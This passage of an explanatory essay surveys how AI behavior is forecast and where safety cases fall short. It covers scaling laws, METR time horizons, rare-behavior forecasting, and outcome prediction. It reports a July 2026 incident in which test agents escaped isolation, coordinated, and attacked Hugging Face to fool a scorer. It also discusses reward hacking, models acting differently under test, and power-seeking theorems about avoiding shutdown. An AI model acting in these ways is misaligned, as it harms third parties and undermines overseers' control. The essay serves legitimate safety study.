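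Psychology is a better comparison for the study of AI behavior than meteorology. Forecasters can rely on pressure and temperature to mean the same thing tomorrow because air molecules of one kind are interchangeable, but a network's organization comes from its data, and developers can change it. Brains also learn from their surroundings, but people change slowly and have similar brains, so a regularity found in one group often holds in another. By contrast, about 40 steps of training changed DeepSeek-V3.1's answers on many subjects, while the same training had no consistent effect on most of the smaller models. Psychology is also worse at predicting individuals than the comparison suggests, as the attempts to forecast children's grades showed.

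Researchers may not have to choose between studying behavior and studying mechanism. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that mechanisms exist at many levels, none of which is the true one. For example, a neuron's firing is part of a mechanism in the brain, and it has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of channels in the cell. They also point out that researchers need careful studies of behavior, especially unusual errors, to form and test ideas about what happens inside an AI system.

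On this view, representation engineering studies mechanism at a coarse level. An observer of Simon's building has to know where the doors are to tell when the room averages will stop working, but doesn't have to follow the air molecules. For a language model, this would mean knowing which prompts and kinds of training shift a direction such as honesty, or stop it from affecting the answers. That requires looking inside the network, but in much less detail than a full account of its circuits would.

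## Which features of AI behavior have been predicted, and is that enough for safety decisions?

Developers have predicted the training loss of large language models very accurately. Researchers have predicted average capability moderately well and success on single questions fairly well, but nobody seems to have predicted the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Predicting a pattern is enough for a safety decision when one precaution works against every outcome that fits the pattern, but it is not enough to rule out a rare, disastrous failure that many copies of a model might share.

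### Training loss

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources spent on training it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses this one for the loss:

L(C) = a·C^b + c

Here C is the amount of compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because even a perfect predictor can't always know which word comes next. Developers fit a, b and c to the losses of small models and then calculate the loss of a large one. Suppose three small runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute have losses of 3.00, 2.59 and 2.26. These fit a = 2, b = −0.1 and c = 1, so a run with 10,000 units should have a loss of about 1.80.

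OpenAI used the formula to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code, from models trained with thousands of times less compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and reports that the prediction was highly accurate. Outsiders can't verify this, but they have better evidence from Marin, an open research project that published a forecast for its largest model in advance. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation of a smaller model in the same series, the forecast was within 0.2 percent of the actual loss and took 300 times less compute than the training run.

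The loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, which helps explain why it is steady from one run to the next, but not why it follows this particular curve. Predictions from the curve also require accurate constants. In the example, if the true value of b were −0.11, the part of the loss above the floor would be about 2 percent lower than predicted for each factor of ten beyond the small runs, or 9 percent lower at a factor of 10,000. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that changing the training method or the data can change the curve itself.

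Researchers disagree about how far to trust such extrapolations. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, find that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow for models larger than those used in the fit. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found laws fitted to small models unreliable, but in its own experiments, the laws held with careful tuning, even for models with a few million weights.

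An early scaling law shows why a good fit isn't enough. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 12 percent. Its formula implied that the loss could keep falling toward zero. The paper also found that two of its equations contradict each other at a scale far beyond the models it studied, so at least one of them must fail by that point.

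### Time horizons

A lower loss means better predictions of text, but most people want to know what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates time horizons from 228 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering.

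METR found that the time horizon of the best models has grown exponentially, but the doubling time depends heavily on which years METR fits. The table extends each trend for one year from Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated horizon was 320 minutes.

| Models fitted | Doubling time | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours |

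The predicted pattern is the same in all three rows, but the last forecast is nearly five times the first. We can't choose between them from the fit alone, because the faster growth of recent years may or may not last. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member writes that forecasts made a month earlier seemed much too conservative. The long-run trend had implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026.

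The estimates also depend on the tasks. When METR changed its set of tasks and its testing software, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's horizon fell by 57 percent. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

The tests then became too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* says most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The exponential trend may have continued after that, but METR could no longer check it with these tasks.

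### Sudden abilities

Average scores over many tests are easier to predict than scores on individual tests. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* reports that overall scores are moderately predictable from compute. Forecasts for individual tasks are less accurate but still do better than chance or a simple average.

Some abilities are hard to predict because they seem to appear suddenly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the apparent suddenness often comes from how the abilities are scored.

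Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.5, independently of the others, it gives a correct answer about 0.1 percent of the time. This rises to 11 percent when the probability per token is 0.8, and to 60 percent when it is 0.95. The model can therefore improve steadily on single tokens while its score on whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply.

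Developers can use this to forecast some jumps. Marin reports that its smaller models score near chance on standard tests even while the probabilities they give to correct answers improve smoothly. The project extends that smooth curve to larger models, then uses results from other models to convert the probabilities into test scores. Users still see a jump, because they need the whole answer to be right. The forecast of the probabilities also has to be accurate, since in the example raising the probability per token from 0.90 to 0.92 raises the score from 35 to 43 percent.

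*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some abilities still appeared suddenly. It also reports that test scores followed a simple curve as the loss decreased for only 18 (39 percent) of 46 tasks from an earlier study. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or jumped.

The trends depended on details that seem minor. On one conversational question-answering test, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which of two training datasets looked better. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks shared by two studies and found that the trends differed between the studies on three of them. One of the three, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too small a range of losses.

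The 39 percent figure therefore describes particular experiments, not a fixed property of language models. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may make more tasks predictable. Until then, anyone extrapolating a test score has to check that it follows a regular curve in their own setting.

The average loss may also discard useful information. Two models with the same average can differ in which tokens they predict well, and a mathematics score presumably depends more on some tokens than on others. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to forecast test scores from the losses on individual tokens, and reports better forecasts than a standard curve based on the average.

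OpenAI had mixed success predicting GPT-4's abilities. Before the model finished training, the company registered predictions of its score on a test of writing Python functions. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six levels of difficulty. Its predictions were accurate for most levels, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict." For example, on a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of its outcome, larger models had been doing worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

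### Will a model answer this question correctly?

People who use a model usually want to know how it will do on a particular task, which an average score predicts poorly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, but someone who knew only this score would have to predict the same chance of success on the easiest problem as on the hardest.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rate what each question demands. They wrote 18 sets of instructions for rating qualities such as how much logical reasoning and specialized knowledge a question requires and how unusual it is. A language model then used the instructions to rate 16,108 questions, mostly from 0 to 5. A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

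Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. To make precise forecasts, Zhou and colleagues fitted a statistical classifier for each of 15 models, using the ratings and a measure of how easily someone could guess the answer.

They scored the forecasts by how often the classifier gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasts score 1. The classifiers averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to forecast success from the text of the question did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.69 on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore seem to capture something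 that also applies to new material.

The probabilities were also close to the actual success rates on average, differing by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. Forecasts worsened more for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the same method, reports that the method's predictions on new tasks are about 88 percent accurate for models such as GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered 71 percent of the researchers' questions correctly, so always predicting success on those questions would have been right 71 percent of the time. The method clearly improves on that, but about one in eight of its predictions is still wrong.

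These ratings predict success without describing any circuit, so they are good candidates for the summary variables discussed in the previous section. But they only estimate whether a model can do something, and for safety decisions a developer may also need to know whether it will. Zhou and colleagues invite others to add scales for a model's values and tendencies.

### Behaviors too rare to appear in tests

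A test with 1,000 prompts will usually miss a behavior that occurs once in 100,000, but a popular model receives billions of prompts a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate such risks from small tests.

Their method starts from the fact that a prompt can have a small chance of producing an unwanted answer even if it hasn't done so yet. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability and estimate it by generating many answers to the same prompt or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

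The largest of these probabilities create most of the danger. Let Q(n) be the level that one prompt in n exceeds. Drawing on the statistics of extreme events, Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−log Q(n) ≈ k·n^(−s)

where k and s are constants that they fit to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. For example, suppose the most dangerous 1 percent of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1 percent have at least 10⁻⁴. Making n ten times larger has multiplied the exponent by 2/3. If this continues, the top 0.01 percent reach about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2 percent, and the top 0.001 percent reach about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7 percent. The developer should then expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce the behavior about once in 60 tries, although no prompt in a test of 1,000 came close to that.

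Small probabilities also add up. If 5,000 prompts each have a 0.1 percent chance of producing the behavior, the chance that at least one does is more than 99 percent.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000. In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 percent were. Some forecasts missed by much more, mainly when the probabilities were tiny. Their method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve. Their forecasts were similarly accurate for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down.

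The method forecasts how common the worst prompts will be, but not what they will be. Finding realistic examples of a rare behavior is a separate problem. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways to generate them and reports that no earlier training method did better than the simple baseline of collecting real examples and training the model on them.

The forecasts also rely on future prompts resembling those in the test. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model and that people may start using it for new purposes. They checked forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, but going from a thousand prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

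### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test measured how well the agents could exploit software flaws. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

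Researchers already knew that AI systems sometimes engage in reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. When METR revised its tests in January, it changed or removed some tasks partly because models could cheat on them too easily. So the general pattern was predictable, and someone who knew that the agents were trying to pass could also have expected them to look for a way around a task they couldn't solve.

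The event itself depended on a particular combination of circumstances. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and a shared service let the agents notice one another. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check their methods, so they kept looking for a way to deceive it. METR found that the agents achieved things together that they couldn't have achieved alone.

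In Scheall's terms, this looks more like a theory problem than a data problem. Before the test, OpenAI could have found out that some tasks were impossible and that the agents could communicate. It was harder to predict that these facts, together with a mistaken belief about the scorer, would lead to an attack on another company.

### When a pattern is enough

Preventing the incident didn't require a precise forecast of it. A developer who expects some agents to attack the scorer can check that every task is solvable, test whether the agents are isolated, and stop the run if they start to communicate. None of these precautions requires knowing which agent will cheat or how. The developer does have to predict the right kind of failure, however, because precautions against one kind may not prevent another.

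Predicting a pattern is also enough when failures are frequent and cheap. If a customer-service model sometimes gives a wrong refund and the mistakes are independent, the company can forecast how many there will be, as a life insurer forecasts deaths, and set aside money to cover them.

A rate that is acceptable for refunds may be far too high for a disaster. Suppose a model causes one with a probability of one in a billion per use, and people use it a billion times. If the uses are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is

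1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63 percent

To reduce this to 1 percent, the developer has to lower the rate to about one in 100 billion.

Nobody can confirm such a rate by ordinary testing. If a behavior doesn't appear in m independent tests, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that its rate is below about 3/m. Showing that a rate is below one in a billion would therefore take about 3 billion tests without a failure, and showing that it is below one in 100 billion would take about 300 billion. The method of Jones and colleagues needs far fewer tests, but it works only if the pattern among the most dangerous prompts continues well beyond the range in which they checked it.

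### Copies that fail together

Insurers rely on their customers' misfortunes being nearly independent. But copies of an AI model have the same weights, so a prompt that makes one copy fail will often make the others fail too. If a thousand agents read the same misleading web page, they may all make the same mistake on the same day. Agents that communicate can also spread a harmful plan, as they did in the Hugging Face attack.

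Suppose a model still fails once in a billion uses on average, but every failure comes from one trigger. The trigger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing during a billion uses, and if it appears, the model fails 1,000 times. The expected number of failures is one, the same as if failures were independent. But the chance of any failure is 0.1 percent instead of 63 percent, and the standard deviation is about 32 instead of 1.

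For the same average failure rate, correlation makes failures rarer but larger, so it doesn't necessarily make a first failure more likely. This is bad for an insurer, which may collect premiums for years before a thousand customers claim at once. Signing up more users of the same model doesn't help. Covering users of different models helps only if the models fail for different reasons, and models trained on similar text may not.

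Correlation also weakens the evidence from tests. The 3/m calculation assumes that each test is a separate chance to see the failure. If the trigger is a date that hasn't arrived yet or a document that nobody has written, 3 billion tests won't reveal the failure, and running more won't help.

The randomness in text generation makes copies of a model somewhat independent. If a prompt has a 1 percent chance of eliciting misbehavior, about one in a hundred copies that receive it will misbehave. This protection disappears as the probability approaches 100 percent, because nearly every copy that receives the prompt will misbehave.

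### What a safety case can claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In Britain, for example, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to produce one. AI developers could base at least part of a safety case on patterns in their systems' behavior.

A developer could argue, for instance, that a model isn't capable of causing a certain kind of harm. Suppose the harm requires a project that would take an expert 21 hours, and the best model has a time horizon of about 5 hours. The horizon has to double about twice to reach the length of the project, which takes 13 months at METR's slowest rate and 6 months at its fastest. The argument will therefore stop holding at some point, and the developer doesn't know exactly when. Even before then it isn't conclusive, because a model sometimes completes tasks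 longer than its horizon. The developer also can't make the argument once the tests are too easy to measure the best models' horizons.

Developers could also claim that failures are rare in a specified kind of use, and keep checking the claim after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among users' prompts as an early warning. But the claim covers only the model the developer tested. Emergent misalignment shows that a little more training on a narrow task can change a model's answers on many subjects, so a developer who retrains the model has to gather the evidence again.

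A third argument is that the limits around the model would keep it from doing much damage even if it tried. This argument depends mainly on facts about computers and networks, which engineers understand better than they understand the model. The Hugging Face incident shows why they still have to test those limits against capable agents. OpenAI's plan called for isolation, but the system didn't provide it.

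None of these arguments can establish that a capable model with wide access would *never* do something. That would require test results to hold in situations the developer hasn't tested, but the model might recognize a test and behave differently in it. In Anthropic's experiments with the J-space, for example, good behavior in some safety tests depended partly on representations of "fake" and "fictional", which might be absent in real use.

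This is the strongest reason to think a safety case needs knowledge of mechanisms. Kästner and Crook consider such knowledge necessary for anticipating behavior in new situations. If researchers knew what causes a model to refuse a dangerous request, they could check whether that cause would still operate outside the test. They could also learn which failures share a cause, and therefore which copies of the model are likely to fail together.

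The knowledge doesn't have to cover every circuit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that outside investigators should be able to run the models, reproduce the behavior in similar situations and search the training data for earlier incidents. Ideally, they would also train models without certain parts of the data to see whether the behavior changes. Such experiments could identify a cause in the training data even if nobody could trace its effects through the network.

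At present, knowledge of mechanisms can't show that a model will never fail either. The researchers who traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku warned that their method would very likely miss some of what matters in a safety audit. But developers don't need a guarantee of no failures if they limit how much harm a failure can do or how many opportunities the model has to fail. If the failure rate is one in a billion, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent over a billion independent uses but 0.1 percent over a million. Limiting the number of uses gives less protection against a trigger that makes every copy fail, because even a few copies might all receive it. Developers therefore also have to limit what each copy can do.

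## Can one predict what a more capable agent will achieve without predicting what it will do?

A person can often predict what a more capable agent will achieve without knowing how it will do so, which is called outcome prediction. This works only if the person knows the agent's goal, the agent's skill is reliable, and skill affects the result in the agent's environment. For example, a beginner can safely bet on a chess grandmaster without being able to guess the grandmaster's moves. Outcome prediction would be very useful for AI systems, whose individual actions nobody can foresee in detail, but each of these conditions can fail.

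### Knowing the end but not the steps

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on the risks of AI, describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any intersection, but he is confident that they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city, although every turn would then be different. An astronomer predicts the planets' positions by calculating forward from their present ones. Yudkowsky predicts the arrival without using the starting point or being able to predict any of the steps in between.

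He then asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays chess better than an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player trying to predict either man's next move can only guess the best move he can find himself, so his guess is the same for both. Believing that Kasparov is better means expecting the game to end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for him, and a draw or a loss would be evidence against that belief.

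The article *Vingean uncertainty*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers had built a program that played better than they did, so they could not predict all its moves. They still knew that it would try to win, because they had written the rule it used to choose its moves.

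The article also describes RandomBlue, a hypothetical player that picks each move at random, using the probabilities that an observer assigns to Deep Blue's move in the same position. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the forecast of the result is very different. Suppose that ten times in a game the observer can't tell which of two plausible moves loses, and so gives each a probability of 1/2. RandomBlue has a 1 in 1,024 chance of avoiding all ten losing moves, while Deep Blue, if it can tell the moves apart, avoids them every time. The observer can't multiply the ten probabilities for Deep Blue, because they express the observer's ignorance of which move is good.

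Surprise alone therefore doesn't show who will win. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that the more a stronger opponent's move surprises him, the surer he is of losing. A reader replied that a surprising move from someone who plays at random makes you surer of winning. Both are right, because what a surprising move implies depends on the player's skill, which the observer has to judge from other evidence.

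### What a chess rating predicts

Past results provide that evidence. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating and predicts the stronger player's average score from the difference D between two ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. Two equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. With a gap of 400 points, E is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. With a gap of 800, it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. An expected score of 0.91 isn't quite a 91 percent chance of winning, because 82 wins and 18 draws in 100 games give the same score as 91 wins and 9 losses.

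The formula doesn't refer to positions or moves, so someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can use it to make a good forecast.

### Pinballs and thermostats

Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that such forecasts also work for things that aren't intelligent. A pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though nobody can calculate its path off the bumpers. A comment on a later rerun of the post adds that about half of many coin tosses will be heads, though nobody can predict a single toss.

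Unlike the pinball, which stops at the barrier if someone blocks the hole, the driver takes another road if the police close one. Another reader of the post compared the driver to a thermostat, which holds a room at 20 degrees although nobody can say when it will turn on the heating.

Suppose the heater at full power can keep the room 30 degrees warmer than the air outside. To keep the room at 20 degrees, it has to run two thirds of the time when it is 0 degrees outside and one third of the time when it is 10. The weather changes how long the heater runs but not the temperature of the room. But if it is −15 degrees outside, the heater runs all the time and the room reaches only 15. With this setting and this much power, the forecast of 20 degrees holds only when the temperature outside is between −10 and 20.

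For agents in general, the argument has similar premises:

- The observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve.
- The agent is better at achieving it than its opponents are at preventing it.
- The agent's choices can make enough difference to the result.

If all of these hold, the agent will probably reach its goal. In a game between Deep Blue and an amateur, they plainly do.

### When nobody knows the goal

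Deep Blue's programmers wrote down its goal, but developers don't write a language model's goals into its weights. Training rewards certain results, and the model may have learned to pursue something else that led to the same rewards. A mistake about the goal is worse when the agent is skilled. If the friend secretly wants his passenger to miss the flight, knowing the city well makes it easier for him to arrange that.

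An observer who knows an agent's goal also can't predict much about its side effects. The passenger can predict that the driver will reach the airport, but not whether the driver will scrape a parked car on the way. In the Hugging Face incident, observers could have known that the agents were trying to pass a test, but the agents harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. This may be the most serious limit on outcome prediction for safety, because a developer often needs to know what an agent will damage while achieving its goal.

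An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can still predict some of the means it will use. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same things useful, such as energy, money and staying in operation. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. An engineer could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for.

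Alexander Turner and co-authors proved a version of this idea in 2021. In a simple case, an agent can go left, where it is shut down, or right, where it can choose among three other outcomes. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 different orders. The highest reward is on the left in 6 of these and on the right in 18, so an agent that always collects the highest reward avoids being shut down in three quarters of the cases. The theorems extend this reasoning to larger environments with certain symmetries. Under most ways of assigning rewards, the best policy tends to keep more outcomes within reach, which Turner and his co-authors interpret as seeking power.

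The theorems are about optimal policies and don't prove that training produces an agent with such a policy. They also count every assignment of rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately. If developers manage to train an agent that prefers the left outcome, the other 18 orders don't matter. The theorems also don't establish how much power an agent would seek, or whether it would harm anyone to get it. They are a reason to expect a certain pattern from capable agents whose goals nobody has chosen carefully, but they don't give the probability that a particular AI system will resist being shut down.

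### Superhuman players with blind spots

The Elo formula treats skill as a single number, which fails badly in some cases. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to defeat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Amateurs could beat their program, but it won most of its games against KataGo by leading KataGo into a kind of position that it misjudged. A strong amateur learned the method and used it to beat top programs.

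KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo. No set of ratings can describe this, because KataGo's rating would have to be higher than itself. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was still a good basis for predicting its games against other ordinary opponents, but a poor one for predicting its games against someone who had searched for a weakness.

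Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a system can be unpredictable without being more competent if it searches among strategies that people find hard to think about. The program that attacked KataGo did something similar, although KataGo was far better at normal Go.

Researchers later tried to remove the weakness by training KataGo on the positions that had fooled it, repeating the training against new attackers, and using a different network design. These defenses helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers could still beat the defended programs. So removing one gap in a system's skill is weak evidence that no others remain.

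An earlier match had already given reason for caution. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016), written during the match between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, described games that looked even to human experts but that the program won. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note that the way it lost had at least partly invalidated the piece. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, so someone who had predicted only the winner of the match would have been right.

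### What skill can't change

In some situations, more skill hardly helps. Two people who know tic-tac-toe will always draw, and a superhuman player can't beat either of them. An agent may also start too far behind for skill to make up the difference. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a forum post, estimates that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, would lose its advantage over humans if it played without a queen. The estimate isn't based on a match, but some handicap would clearly be large enough to cancel the advantage.

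Chaos is a more general obstacle. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that after about ten days, detailed weather simulations do worse than a guess based on local historical climate. It concludes that even an extremely intelligent agent can't become very skilled at tasks where success depends on predicting chaotic motion.

An agent that can act repeatedly may not need to predict far ahead. Take the chaotic rule that replaces x with 4x(1 − x), and suppose an agent can measure x and change it by up to 0.01 after every step. The value 0.75 maps to itself. Near that value, each step roughly doubles x's deviation from 0.75 and reverses its sign, so 0.754 becomes about 0.742. The agent then adds 0.008 to bring x back to 0.75. From almost every starting point, x eventually comes this close to 0.75, and the agent can then hold it there indefinitely. An observer can then predict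 x far ahead, which was impossible without the agent.

Chaos limits an agent most when the agent must commit long in advance or can't measure the results of its actions. A gambler who bets on next month's weather has to commit in advance. A farmer who can irrigate when it turns dry depends much less on the forecast.

### Errors that serve no goal

Outcome prediction also assumes that the agent's behavior adds up to the pursuit of something. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how far this is true of the failures of language models. They ran the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

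error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from run to run. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

For coding tasks, they recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed. If the code passes a test in a fraction p of runs, the error for that test is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). A test that the code passes 70 percent of the time has an error of 0.30 and a variance of 0.21, so the incoherence, the share of the error that is variance, is 0.7. For multiple tests, they divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. A model that always passes one test and never passes another has an incoherence of 0, while a model that passes each of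 them half the time has the same average score but an incoherence of 0.5.

Hägele and colleagues measured three commercial models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open Qwen3 family on science questions, coding and questions about safety. In all these settings, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions require longer reasoning, which could explain this result, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median amount of reasoning. The answers with more reasoning were substantially more incoherent, although about as many of them were correct.

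The effect of a model's size was less consistent. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, small transformers learned to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. Making the transformers larger reduced their bias much faster than their variance, so they apparently learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

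The paper concludes that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the paper conflates its technical definition of incoherence with the word's ordinary meaning, and that its experiments don't justify conclusions about future alignment problems. The formula for the coding tests supports the first objection, because a model that can't write the necessary code fails every time and so counts as perfectly coherent, although it isn't pursuing a wrong goal.

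*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which groups questions by the length of the reasoning, is compatible with other explanations. Splitting the answers to each question by reasoning length partly answers this criticism. But a model may reason for longer because it has become confused, which would make the length a symptom of the incoherence. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

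The tasks also had clear correct answers. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias could dominate where developers reward the wrong thing, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong reward more consistently. The Hugging Face attack fits this concern, since hundreds of agents working toward one goal are hard to describe as random mistakes. One incident isn't enough to establish which kind of failure is more common, but it shows that more capable systems can fail coherently.

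Incoherent errors are in one respect easier to handle than coherent ones, because averaging reduces them. In an experiment with o4-mini, averaging several answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. If the squared bias is 0.10 and the variance is 0.30, averaging ten answers reduces the variance to 0.03 and the incoherence from 75 to about 23 percent. Weaver's averages can therefore deal with these errors, even though no goal explains them. The method works best before an agent acts, because an agent can't delete a file or send a payment ten times and take the average.

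*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, had earlier proposed that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. An agent that applies a quarter of its capability coherently would then be less effective than one with half the capability that applies three quarters of it coherently. High scores on short tests are therefore not enough to predict that an agent will complete a long project.

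### Does greater intelligence make an agent unpredictable?

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that people can't precisely and consistently predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its goals. He presents this as an impossibility result and suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence. But he grants that the developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero could predict that their programs would try to win. His claim is about actions, so it is compatible with predicting outcomes.

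Yampolskiy's standard is also strict, because it requires predicting an agent's actions "precisely and consistently." Someone who guesses each of a champion's moves correctly 90 percent of the time will get all 40 moves of a game right only about 1.5 percent of the time. They fail the standard but still know a great deal about what the champion will do. This is compatible with the argument about Deep Blue's moves, because the four moves they miss on average may be the ones that win the game. That argument also applies only to unaided people, since anyone who can run a copy of the program can find its next move.

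People can often check an action that they couldn't have predicted. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can verify that 83 times 97 is correct. A chess player who would never have found a forced checkmate in two moves can confirm it by going through the opponent's replies. But some good moves have no such short proof, and a sacrifice that pays off 30 moves later may look like a mistake to everyone who checks it.

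People can sometimes learn the reasons for superhuman moves that at first surprised them. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that corresponded to concepts missing from human games, and kept the ones that another program could learn from examples. They then showed four leading grandmasters chess positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's solutions. The grandmasters afterward did better on new positions of the same kind, though four players are too few to establish how large the effect is.

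AlphaZero seems to have had a modest effect on chess as a whole. The forum post on forecasting superintelligent AGI reports that its main lessons were to advance the pawn on the edge of the board a little more often and to be less afraid of sacrificing pawns. Neither lesson lets a human play at AlphaZero's level. Understanding an action afterward also helps little if the action can't be undone, so a developer who relies on checking has to make the system wait for approval. Even that isn't enough in the case described in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, where an agent that designs a successor has to approve the design without knowing the successor's exact actions.

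### Hayek's ball game again

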